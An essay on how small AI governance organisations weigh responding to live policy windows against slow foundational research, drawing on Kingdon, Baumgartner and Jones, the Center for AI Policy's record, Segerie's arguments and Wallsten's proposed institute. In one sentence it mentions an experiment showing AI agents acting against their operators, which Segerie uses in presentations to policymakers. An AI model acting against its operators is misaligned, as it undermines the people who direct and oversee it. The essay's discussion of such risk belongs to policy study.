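# Policy windows and long-term research: how small AI governance organisations choose where to put their effort

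## The choice, and how political scientists explain policy change

AI governance is the work of making rules and institutions for the development and use of artificial intelligence. Legislatures and government agencies write the binding rules, but much of the analysis they draw on comes from outside government, some of it from non-profit organisations with very few staff. These organisations repeatedly have to choose between responding to decisions that governments are making now and doing slower work that may matter years later.

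A hypothetical AI governance organisation has ten staff, six of whom do research and policy writing. In January, three of the six start a year-long study of how a regulator could check what AI developers report about their own safety tests. In June, the staff of a legislative committee ask the organisation to comment within two weeks on an AI bill that touches the subject of the study. The researchers have done half their interviews and have no findings yet. They can pause to give the committee an informed but unfinished view, which would delay the study, or they can carry on and leave the committee to hear from other people.

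### Three kinds of work

Commenting on the bill is reactive work, meaning that its subject and deadline come from a live decision. Briefings, testimony at hearings, proposed amendments and replies to government consultations are also reactive. The study is foundational research, meaning analysis that an organisation begins without a live decision in view, to clarify a problem or develop options over years. Advocacy is work to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a position, not to work out what that position should be. It can accompany either of the other two. A comment that explains which AI systems a definition in the bill would cover is reactive work with little or no advocacy, while a comment urging the committee to reject the bill is both.

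If we assume a researcher works 45 weeks a year, the study would take 135 person-weeks and the comment six. But a bill seldom leads to only one request. Committee staff call back with questions, amendments arrive, and another legislature copies the text. Six requests of the same size would take 36 person-weeks, more than a quarter of the time needed for the study, and researchers would need further time to pick up the work they had interrupted.

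The organisation's six person-weeks of work produce a few pages about one text and some standing with the officials who asked. Most of those pages are no longer useful once the committee votes. The study should produce a report, perhaps with a draft rule or a measurement method that people can apply to many bills, though quite possibly nobody in government will read it. Advocacy is the hardest of the three to budget for, because a campaign of meetings, coalition calls and press work has no natural end. It produces support from other people, which may or may not turn into votes.

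Existing organisations mix these activities in different proportions. Pautz (2020), in *Think tanks and policy-making*, describes Kent Weaver's typology of three kinds of think tank. Academic think tanks, or "universities without students", stress objectivity. Contract research organisations work mostly on commission from government departments. Advocacy think tanks have a strong ideological bent and openly try to sway debate. Pautz thinks the typology has done some harm because it encourages the belief that expertise is either neutral or partisan, when all policy analysis involves values. Even an organisation that spends its whole year on foundational research makes a political judgement when it chooses its question. Pautz also warns that the influence of think tanks is hard to pinpoint anywhere, so it is much easier to describe what any of these activities produces than what effect it has.

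### Kingdon's three streams

Whether the ten-person organisation should stop its study depends partly on how policy changes. Researchers most often explain policy change with the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon introduced in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon studied the US federal government and rejected the view that policymaking follows an orderly sequence in which officials identify a problem, civil servants work out the options and a leader picks the best one.

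He drew on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who had argued in 1972 that problems, ready-made solutions and occasions for choosing mix together in organisations in no particular order. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the framework as explaining how policy is made under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, give the example of tobacco, which people have seen over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a risk that individuals may choose to run, and as part of an epidemic. More information would not settle which of these views a government should act on.

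Kingdon treated problems, proposals and politics as separate streams of activity, each moving at its own pace. He held that policy changes significantly when somebody brings the three together.

Officials give serious attention to only a few of the many problems they could address, and the scale of the harm does not determine which. Cairney and Zahariadis stress persuasion, and say that the people who win attention for a problem usually tell a simple, emotional story about it, often one that assigns blame. Attention won this way soon shifts elsewhere. They add that, counterintuitively, attention may grow and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. If that is right, the streams are less separate than the metaphor suggests, and a group that has worked out a usable solution has also helped make the problem more visible.

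Proposals develop slowly. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" in which one specialist puts forward an idea and many others revise it. The specialists are researchers, congressional staff, analysts in planning and budget offices, academics and people who work for interest groups. Through this process of softening up, an idea gradually becomes acceptable to them or drops out. They ask whether it would work in practice, whether it fits their values, whether the cost is acceptable, whether the public would tolerate it and whether elected politicians might be receptive. Ideas often survive only in a reduced form. This process takes far longer than a burst of attention lasts, so people develop proposals ahead of the problems they will eventually attach them to, and sometimes for different problems, a pattern known as "solutions chasing problems".

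Kingdon lists lunches, circulated papers, published articles, hearings, testimony and draft bills among the methods of softening up. Several of these are reactive work by the definition above. A comment on a bill that fails may still make an idea familiar to the people who write the next one. This complicates the choice in the opening example, because the two weeks of work in June might contribute to the slow process as well as the fast one.

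Policymakers have to notice the problem and also have a political motive to adopt the proposal. Sometimes those already in office change their minds because they sense a shift in the national mood or hear from parties and interest groups. In many cases, the motive comes only with a new government or a new majority in Congress. Established groups of specialists may also resist ideas from less experienced advocates, although some politicians enjoy a fight with vested interests.

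### What opens a window, and what closes it

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption because attention, a workable proposal and political support coincide. Kingdon described three streams, problems, proposals and politics, but in his account only problems and politics open windows. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) quotes him as writing that a window opens because politics has changed, through a new administration, a shift of seats or a different national mood, or because a new problem has captured officials' attention. A research organisation works mostly on proposals, so its main influence is over whether a usable one is ready when a window opens.

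Writers on the framework differ about how many streams have to meet. Cairney and Zahariadis say all three must. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* puts the minimum for successful agenda setting at two. Part of the disagreement probably arises because an issue can reach the agenda without becoming policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as a government selecting one idea among competing alternatives and formally making it policy. Legislators can hold a hearing with only a worrying problem and an interested politician, but they need a drafted text to pass a statute.

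Windows also close, often because attention moves to a different problem before anyone has acted. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, relays a summary of Kingdon's reasons for windows closing: the problem seems to have gone away, people decide that the effort is getting nowhere, the crisis passes or a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Outside organisations have most control over the last of these, and they can make it more likely by pressing rival drafts on the same committee.

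Policy entrepreneurs are the individuals or groups who join the streams, investing time and reputation in attaching a proposal to a problem when a window opens. Elected politicians and leaders of interest groups can be entrepreneurs, and Pautz applies the term to think tanks. Kingdon wrote that such advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) likens them to surfers, who can wait for a wave and ride it but cannot make one. Cairney and Zahariadis include luck in their description of entrepreneurs, along with knowledge, power and tenacity.

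### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Kingdon thought it "a grave mistake" to regard the policy process as essentially random, because elections, budgets and reauthorisations (the renewal of laws that would otherwise lapse) open windows on dates that anyone can look up. Other windows, such as those opened by an air crash, come without warning. Howlett used Kingdon's work to distinguish four types of window, according to whether a window begins in politics or in a problem and how far institutional routine governs it. The table gives examples of each type and shows roughly how much notice an outside organisation could expect.

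| Type of window | What opens it | Illustration | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A procedure with a known date | A budget, or a law due for renewal | Months or years |
| Discretionary political | The choice of an individual politician or official | A committee chair takes up a bill | Weeks |
| Spillover problem | A related issue whose window is already open | A debate on data privacy draws in AI | Some, for people who follow the related issue |
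| Random problem | An accident or crisis | An airliner crashes | None |

Howlett inferred that the more routine a type of window is, the more often it should occur and the easier it should be to predict. The letter in the opening example announces a discretionary window. If the bill had renewed an expiring law, the organisation could have timed its study to finish before the committee met. Elections are only partly predictable. The date of a scheduled election is known in advance, but a surprising result can replace most of the people an organisation has spent years briefing.

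Focusing events, at the unpredictable end, are sudden, visible events, such as accidents, that draw attention to a problem. They act on the problem stream. An accident does not produce a workable proposal, and it may not change anybody's political interests. The attention may not last either. Kingdon observed that on a crowded agenda a disaster needs to reinforce a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Two similar accidents could therefore have quite different consequences, depending on what officials had been hearing in the years before.

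### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon explains why particular proposals are taken up when they are. In the early 1990s Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, asked more broadly why the same institutions produce many small adjustments and, occasionally, a radical change. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes sharply. They took the name from a debate in evolutionary biology about whether species change gradually or in bursts.

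Their explanation starts with limited attention. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations decide, had pointed out that a person can give conscious attention to only one thing at a time. Governments partly escape this limit by dividing the work. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that thousands of issues move forward at the same time, each in its own community of officials, legislators and interested groups, out of public view. Bargaining inside these communities produces small changes. Congress and the president take up prominent issues one or a few at a time, and major change tends to come when an issue reaches them.

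A single interest sometimes dominates one of the specialist communities. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, in which a settled set of institutions is in charge of an issue, supported by a simple and widely accepted image of it. Civil nuclear power in the United States had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Members of a monopoly dampen pressure for change. The nuclear power monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked the technology to danger and environmental damage.

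The other part of the explanation is friction, the difficulty of reaching a decision. Some friction is mental, since policymakers have to notice a signal, decide what kind of problem it shows and devise a response. The rest is institutional, as when a constitution requires a supermajority to pass legislation. Friction delays the response until pressure is strong enough to overcome it, and then policy changes abruptly. Baumgartner and colleagues describe governments as alternating between underreaction and overreaction.

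When policy shifts suddenly, each change makes further change more likely, as happened with US crime policy in the late 1960s. Crime was rising and there had been disorder in many cities. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings, which had previously moved separately, all increased together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together, and the issue returned to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to call any of the three the primary cause, because each reinforced the others.

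They also compare policy to a pile of sand. As grains fall at a steady rate, they cause many small slides and a few huge ones, and an ordinary grain can start a huge slide. An observer therefore cannot infer the size of a policy change from the size of the event before it. The results of a burst of policy change tend to last, because the new agencies and rules stay in place after the public has lost interest. This is one way lock-in happens, where an early rule or framing persists after people know of better ones.

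When a country makes policy in several places, there are more obstacles to change but also more openings for it. Baumgartner and colleagues note that campaigners who fail in one American institution may succeed in another, and that states can sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda. A small organisation therefore has more live decisions it could respond to, with the same number of staff.

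### Where the theories agree, and what they leave open

Both theories are based on limited attention, and both explain sudden policy change by slow causes. For Kingdon the slow cause is the softening up of proposals, and for Baumgartner and Jones it is the build-up of pressure against friction. The theories are similar enough that Baumgartner and colleagues use Kingdon's term, a window of opportunity, for what happened to crime policy in 1968. The theories differ on timing. Kingdon stressed the windows that open on schedule, whereas Howlett counts Baumgartner and Jones among those who see a much more random process.

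Neither theory covers the whole course of a policy. Kingdon's framework was originally an account of agenda setting, and DeLeo and colleagues treat its use for later decisions, implementation and the size of a policy change as extensions. Punctuated equilibrium offers an explanation of why change comes in bursts, but it is much less helpful for predicting which of several competing drafts will become law during one. Kingdon's list of tests for proposals is more useful to an organisation that wants to know whether its own draft will succeed.

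Both theories also began with American institutions. The outline of Kingdon's theory fits other countries well. Zahariadis found that the joining of streams led to privatisation in the same basic way in Britain, France and Germany, and that the German window came with reunification. Decker's *Explaining Digital Regulation through the Multiple Streams Framework* studies three European Union digital laws, including the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, and is more cautious about applying the theory there. Researchers have usually looked for European equivalents of American institutions. Decker considers this a useful start but not enough, because so many public and private bodies share the power to regulate in the EU.

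A more serious charge is that people recognise windows only in hindsight. An analyst can call the months before a bill passes a window, or say that the streams never joined if the bill fails. Used this way, the framework fits every outcome and helps nobody decide anything in advance. Loose definitions make this easier. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn of confusing a metaphor with a model, and DeLeo and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not definitions. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their own theory has limits too. They write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and that predictions about particular policies work only in calm periods or where researchers already know which campaigns succeeded.

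The charge is damaging for an organisation that must answer a letter in June, though it does not apply equally to every kind of window. One remedy is to date possible windows using evidence independent of the outcome. Howlett did this for Canada, comparing mentions of six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992 with the dates of elections, budget speeches and other scheduled events. Debate on all six rose and fell in cycles, a pattern that purely random windows would not have produced. However, mentions measure attention, and an issue can return to debate every year without any change in the law. DeLeo and colleagues describe a second remedy, a programme of shared hypotheses that researchers can test. The central one is that agenda change becomes more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready to join and an entrepreneur promotes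 the change. An organisation can check beforehand whether the committee has set a date, whether the bill has a committed sponsor and whether anyone has a text that would work, but it cannot check whether political support will last until the vote.

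## The case for acting on live openings now

An organisation that put its study aside to answer the committee's letter could defend the choice with an argument that two heads of AI policy organisations have made at length. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, wrote the seven-essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance* that year. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, wrote *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Both think that AI governance already has more good ideas than it can use, that it lacks people to take them to the officials who could adopt them, and that there is little time left to do so.

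### Ideas without champions

Green-Lowe expects AI companies, if nothing changes, to release a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system that is far more capable than people and pursues goals nobody intended. He thinks billions could die. He wants the US Congress to pass laws that change the companies' incentives, because Congress can overrule both large companies and state legislatures and rarely repeals its own laws. Research cannot change anyone's incentives until somebody with power acts on it, so he ranks work by how directly it could change the rules.

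| Steps removed | Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Making and enforcing rules | Legislators pass a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Persuading the people who make rules | Meetings with officials, questions for a hearing, open letters, lawsuits |
| 2 | Drafting, and gathering material for advocates | Model bills, opinion polls, surveys of state law |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals or suggesting new ones | A paper on where to set a compute threshold, the amount of training calculation that triggers a legal duty |
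| 4 | General analysis | Overviews of risk, economic forecasts |

On this ranking, the two-week comment in the opening example is three steps removed. It can have an effect only if somebody has drafted a workable bill, others are promoting it and politicians are listening. A live bill in committee at least meets the first condition, which the year-long study can't count on. But Green-Lowe would want the researchers to do more than comment. If they brought replacement wording to a meeting with the committee's staff, they would be only one or two steps removed.

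He calls his examples of remote research excellent, including a 73-page report from RAND, the American research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. But the report recommends further studies, and he found nothing in it that a named official could act on.

Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. In December 2024 CAIP met at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. People with so little time and background will not turn a journal article into a bill. Many policies are therefore what Green-Lowe calls "orphaned", meaning that researchers have published the idea but nobody has drafted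 it as law or championed it. Compute monitoring, under which a government would track who holds large numbers of AI chips, will remain an idea until someone drafts a bill and takes it to Congress.

Green-Lowe also draws on Kingdon's multiple streams framework. He argues that a strong coalition can probably pass a mediocre policy in a month when the news is full of AI, while an excellent policy with weak support will fail in a month when nobody is paying attention. He concludes that advocates should make many reasonable attempts rather than wait for a perfect one. He thinks almost any rule would be better than the present lack of rules, though people who worry about lock-in disagree.

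Green-Lowe compares the field to a building site to explain why advocates should outnumber researchers. It makes sense to employ a full-time surveyor on a site with 1,000 builders, but if there are only two, the surveyor should pick up a hammer. He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Suppose each advocate alone produces one unit of influence, and each researcher raises every advocate's output by a fraction *e*. With *A* advocates and *R* researchers, total influence is *A*(1 + *eR*). One more advocate adds 1 + *eR*, and one more researcher adds *eA*. If there are at least as many researchers as advocates, the extra advocate adds more, however useful the research is. For a fixed total staff, the best split has 1/*e* more advocates than researchers.

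The formula assumes that research works only by making today's advocates more effective, and that advocates without research still do some good. Critics of Green-Lowe could reject both assumptions. Under the first, a finding that officials pick up directly, or ten years later, has no value. As for the second, if advocates might press for a harmful rule, we would have to multiply their influence by the value of what they ask for, which can be negative. Research that corrected the request could then be worth more than any number of extra meetings.

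### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. If each researcher made every advocate 1% more effective, this workforce would have about 169 units of influence under the formula above. The same people split into 179 advocates and 79 researchers would have about 321.

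He made the count in a few hours from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He split managers by what their staff did, and support staff by the work of the organisation as a whole. He left out government employees, professors without a post at a policy institute, technical safety researchers, groups that mainly recruit or raise money, and anyone who seemed to want AI companies to decide everything for themselves. He wrote that he made snap judgements about whether a person worked on AI governance at all.

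He lowered the ratio by excluding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and large British research groups such as GovAI, where he counted 32 research posts. Leaving out CAIP's own ten staff raised it, but it would still have been about 3.1 if all ten had counted as advocates. He also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy. Assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, he estimated roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one.

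Green-Lowe had an interest in this estimate because he was raising money for an advocacy group when he made it. Readers cannot check his classifications because he did not publish the list of names. He said that many organisations value discretion and that a list would distract from his argument, but he offered to show it to people he trusted who had a specific concern. Others could repeat the exercise from public sources.

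The job titles are also misleading. A policy analyst who spends the year writing amendments and answering consultations does reactive work but is counted as a researcher. The ratio therefore cannot show how the field divides its time between live decisions and foundational research. At best, it shows that few people's main job was persuading officials.

### Political will as the bottleneck

Segerie builds on Green-Lowe's ratio, arguing that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures that they are not applying. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the industry's best practices would score 59% on the same scale. Segerie also points to DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that sell made-to-order DNA check what customers are buying. Specialists have recommended it for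 years and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it is still not compulsory.

The ratings only partly support him. The gap between 35% and 59% covers measures that at least one company already takes, so pressure might close it. The remaining 41 points are for measures that no company has taken, and the score alone doesn't show whether those need research or just a law.

Segerie describes four stages of belief that a policymaker passes through. At level 0, policymakers know that serious people think advanced AI is a large problem. At level 1, they are convinced that it could threaten human survival. At level 2, they actively work on the threat, and at level 3 they keep doing so even when it hurts them politically or they have no allies. He defines political will as the distribution of influential people across these stages. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers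 he has met in international forums have not reached level 0. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and he counted about three at level 3.

A commenter on the essay proposed eight stages instead, separating private agreement from a public statement, and a single action from regular effort. Segerie accepted the change. It makes progress easier to measure, because an outsider can observe a speech or a sponsored bill but has to guess at a belief.

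He wants advocates to concentrate on the 100 people worldwide who set the direction of AI policy and the 1,000 or so around them, including advisers, civil servants and leading journalists. He says that a president mostly reflects the views of advisers, and that even a well-designed law achieves little if the officials in charge of it do not care. He thinks most of these people have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. They hear from industry far more often. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

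Segerie argues that officials need to hear the same point repeatedly from people who reached it independently. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations had a very small effect on voters' attitudes, about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff achieves almost nothing on its own. Funders who share researchers' preference for novelty tend to see a second group making the same case as redundant, and he asks them to stop doing so.

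Doorstep canvassing is an imperfect guide to how ministerial advisers form opinions, because advisers have professional reasons to listen and can ask for follow-up. If the comparison does hold, advocacy also requires many meetings. Reaching 1,000 people four times each would take 4,000, about ten times as many as CAIP held with congressional offices during its existence. A small organisation can hold only a few of these, and their value depends on whether other groups hold the rest.

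Segerie proposes moving the American ratio to one advocate per researcher, and perhaps to three. On Green-Lowe's figures, about 73 researchers would have to move into advocacy to reach one advocate per researcher, and about 138 to reach three. Segerie acknowledges that he runs a think tank that does this kind of work and advises readers to discount his view for that reason.

One of Segerie's statistics has needed correction. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in 15, while 518 mentioned "cyber". A commenter had an AI model search the submissions for meaning instead of exact words and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie agreed that the original search was too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% of submissions discussed human extinction or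 permanent disempowerment, so his point still holds in a weaker form.

### The research he would still fund

Segerie wants research to continue. He would fund studies of how to convince people, since he knows of almost no systematic work on what moves a cabinet adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control. He would also fund work that turns political will into requirements, such as risk-modelling methods that the European Union's AI Office could hold companies to, and audits of the danger thresholds companies set for themselves. He also wants better measures of political will and a shared library of safety techniques that smaller developers could install cheaply.

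His list also includes demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In all his presentations to policymakers, he uses one experiment on AI agents that act against their operators. He used to think the field had enough such demonstrations, but changed his mind after seeing how well this one worked. Finally, he would fund research that might prove him wrong, because advocates who never test their own position may lock in the wrong demand.

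Much of this is reactive work or close to it, but some would take years, and he still considers open questions, such as whether software can have experiences, proper subjects for long study. He objects to further study of risks that people already understand well enough to act on. On Think Tanks' *From instinct to systematic prioritisation* makes a similar distinction between policies that are already well researched and need only a champion, and policies that need years of groundwork before advocacy can begin. Whether an organisation should answer the committee therefore depends partly on which kind of policy is in the bill. Segerie's case is strong for DNA screening, but the study in the opening example, on how a regulator could check developers' reports about their own tests, may well be about a policy that still needs years of groundwork.

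Several commenters questioned this point. One doubted that present best practices would be enough. Segerie replied that he had never claimed they would be enough for a superintelligence, and that people would find out where they fall short by applying them. Another commenter asked whether safety tests designed for today's models would suit future systems that keep learning after release. If not, a campaign to make the tests compulsory might do harm. Segerie answered that compulsory testing by outsiders would help reveal when existing methods stop working, but the commenter's worry about priorities is still fair.

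A professional advocate who commented on the essay agreed with most of it but warned against treating research on persuasion as a rival to advocacy. The advocate described a randomised trial in which Social Change Lab tested how about 3,500 people responded to eleven possible harms from AI. Participants raised job loss most readily, but it was among the least effective harms at making them willing to act, and extinction resonated least of all. Advocates who repeat a badly chosen message could waste many meetings.

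Another reader thought the whole effort was premature. In this reader's view, legislators regulate hypothetical dangers badly and will act effectively only after something has gone wrong. Segerie rejects waiting for a crisis. One reason is that most of the officials he met after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos model in 2026 took an interest only in cybersecurity.

### What CAIP could show for its work

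CAIP put Green-Lowe's theory into practice. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and most of them soon moved on. It reached its full strength of ten only in January 2025, and Green-Lowe estimates that it averaged about six full-time staff. Besides lobbying, it published a model bill in April 2024, the Responsible AI Act, under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems and a small government office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. A year later CAIP revised the bill to rely less on bureaucracy and appeal more to Republicans.

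By May 2025 the organisation had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events, and news outlets had quoted it in 46 pieces, but these figures only measure activity. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings over two years would cover only about 50 offices, and Congress has 535 voting members.

Legislators' later actions are better evidence. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits strengthened a safety office's powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed in support of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer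 checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and some of his wording resembled CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

The accepted edits are the most direct of these effects, because they changed the text of a bill. But Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington's confidentiality norms, so outsiders cannot verify the account. None of the three bills became law. The resemblance in the Kean letter suggests influence but does not prove it. A former CAIP employee who reviewed the organisation's record concluded that "we don't really know" whether it had an impact.

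Green-Lowe had not expected quick results. Congress had an unusually unproductive session, and he aimed to make CAIP's proposals familiar to staff, so that they would turn to CAIP when a disaster or a change in public mood made them want to legislate. This is a reasonable defence, and it makes two years without a law weak evidence against him. Researchers also use it to defend studies that nobody has used yet. If an advocacy group mainly prepares for a later moment, it loses some of its claimed advantage over slow research, because the value of both is hard to observe in the meantime.

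### Why CAIP closed

CAIP ran out of money. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for roughly one more month. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individuals who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety work.

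Green-Lowe blames the funders' habits. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate on the teams that award AI safety grants, and found that these teams mostly worked without written criteria. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services in which every applicant could see the scoring rules, and he complained that nobody had ever told CAIP how many meetings or amendments would count as success. The former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. American tax law is part of the reason, because donors cannot deduct gifts to non-profits of CAIP's type and many foundations cannot easily fund them.

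The same former employee also blamed CAIP itself, saying that it had hired too fast, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that two early team members had left because of disagreement over strategy. The employee gave these failings more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world. Before the closure, a reader of CAIP's appeal for donations had argued that when every large funder has passed on an organisation, they may know something that small donors do not, and they have little incentive to publish it. But one donor gave $10,000 after judging CAIP the best use of additional money in the field, and Segerie later wrote that its strategy had looked sound to him.

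A standing preference for research could explain why advocacy groups receive little, but it does not easily explain why CAIP's funding fell so sharply within a year. Donors must have changed their opinion of CAIP or of politics. Some told Green-Lowe that third parties had advised against CAIP, and others that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. CAIP's closure is therefore poor evidence about whether advocacy works, though it does show how easily an organisation can lose what advocacy builds. The model bill is still available for anyone to use, but two years of contacts with congressional staff lost most of their value once the people who held them had gone to other jobs.

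### The cost of being seen as an advocate

Segerie considers an objection to his argument that affects his own organisation, CeSIA. Officials and diplomats invite CeSIA to technical discussions partly because they regard it as a serious, expert organisation, and he says international institutions have a "glass ceiling" for groups that only advocate. If an organisation campaigns, officials may stop asking for its analysis, or may read that analysis as an argument for one side.

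His first answer is that the objection concerns who should advocate and how, not how much advocacy the field as a whole needs, because mature policy fields have both insiders and outside campaigners. His second is that speaking frankly has fewer drawbacks now that so many prominent people have made public statements about the risks. The first answer is sound for a funder who supports twenty organisations. It is less help to an organisation with ten staff, which has a single reputation and cannot easily present some of its people as neutral experts and others as campaigners.

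CeSIA's own conduct shows how strong the pull towards caution is. It removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, a decision Segerie now considers a mistake. When a commenter urged him to restore the page, warning that a staffer who looked at the site would conclude that the danger was not real, he replied that this was not a priority because the site served mostly to help CeSIA gain access to people it wanted to reach. CeSIA also hesitated for two weeks over a joint consultation submission written by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had backed a call for international limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA eventually declined to sign and sent its own submission.

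Green-Lowe thinks keeping a low profile is a mistake. Politicians who believe that a group is an ordinary think tank with a passing interest in AI have no special reason to call it in an emergency, he argues, and those who see through the presentation have a reason to distrust it. CAIP was open about its purpose and still got meetings with senior staff, some of whom asked for its advice. Both men argue only from their own experience, and nobody in the exchange cites a measurement of how much less officials trust experts who start to campaign.

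CAIP was open about its purpose, but it still could not ask for whatever it thought best. Green-Lowe believed that a worldwide halt to superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, they stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. CAIP centred its model bill on compulsory audits instead, because staff responded to that proposal by inviting it back to meet more senior colleagues.

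## The case for slow foundational research

People who favour slower research doubt that anyone can know yet whether audits would make AI systems safer, and congressional interest in CAIP's audits does not show that they would. Some think the field lacks concepts, others think it lacks technical tools, and a third group worries mostly about the harm a bad early rule could do.

### Proposals that talk past each other

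Segerie thinks the bottleneck is political will. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, says it is not. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he argues that more summits and bills will achieve little because nobody has laid the foundations for thinking rigorously about how to govern AI development.

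Wallsten starts with the term "AI safety", which can mean research to make systems pursue the goals their designers intended, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering to make products reliable, or the design of governing institutions. An alignment researcher and a Pentagon strategist may both call for AI safety but want different experts to do different things. He thinks the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced so little partly because governments had not agreed on the questions.

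He also describes gaps in the research. Few studies have tested whether a summit, a code of conduct or a safety institute changed what companies did. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, recorded that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The report could not establish whether these frameworks reduce risk. Methods for verifying agreements are immature, and formal models of competition between AI developers have little supporting data.

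There is better evidence for these research gaps than for the claim that confused language explains political failure. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain refused to sign the declaration because the text did too little on governance and security, and the United States refused because it leaned too far towards regulation. More precise terms would have made that disagreement clearer without ending it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure. Green-Lowe could use this to argue that companies need different incentives.

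Wallsten proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars, plus visitors, that would work on these problems for a decade or more. It would publish models of competition, scenarios for regulators, analyses of governance failures and yearly assessments of whether companies' safety frameworks constrain their behaviour. It would cost about $12 million a year, which a $250 million endowment could cover by paying out 4.8% annually. AI companies and foundations would provide the money but get no board seats, no veto and no right to take it back.

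Wallsten designed his institute to avoid the ways other institutions ended. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 although donors were still willing to support it. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its mission in 2025, less than two years after founding it. Wallsten therefore wants his institute to be outside both universities and government, and preferably far from Washington and Brussels.

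Funders could instead spend the $12 million a year on seven groups with CAIP's minimum budget. Wallsten answers that having no tested concepts in five or ten years could be a much larger loss and harder to recover from, though he calls the institute a bet. His argument gives limited support to the ten-person organisation in the opening example, because he describes existing evaluations by small teams as valuable but ad hoc, and a year-long study by three researchers would be another.

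### The RAND precedent

Wallsten's model is RAND, the research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy. In the late 1940s the United States had nuclear weapons but no theory of how to live with them. Some officials wanted to hand nuclear materials to an international authority, and some strategists wanted a preventive war. Over about fifteen years, researchers in and around RAND developed ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first. Wallsten believes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on this work.

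By that account, the treaty came twenty years after RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948. An AI institute founded in 2026 would reach the same point in 2046, which is too late for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years.

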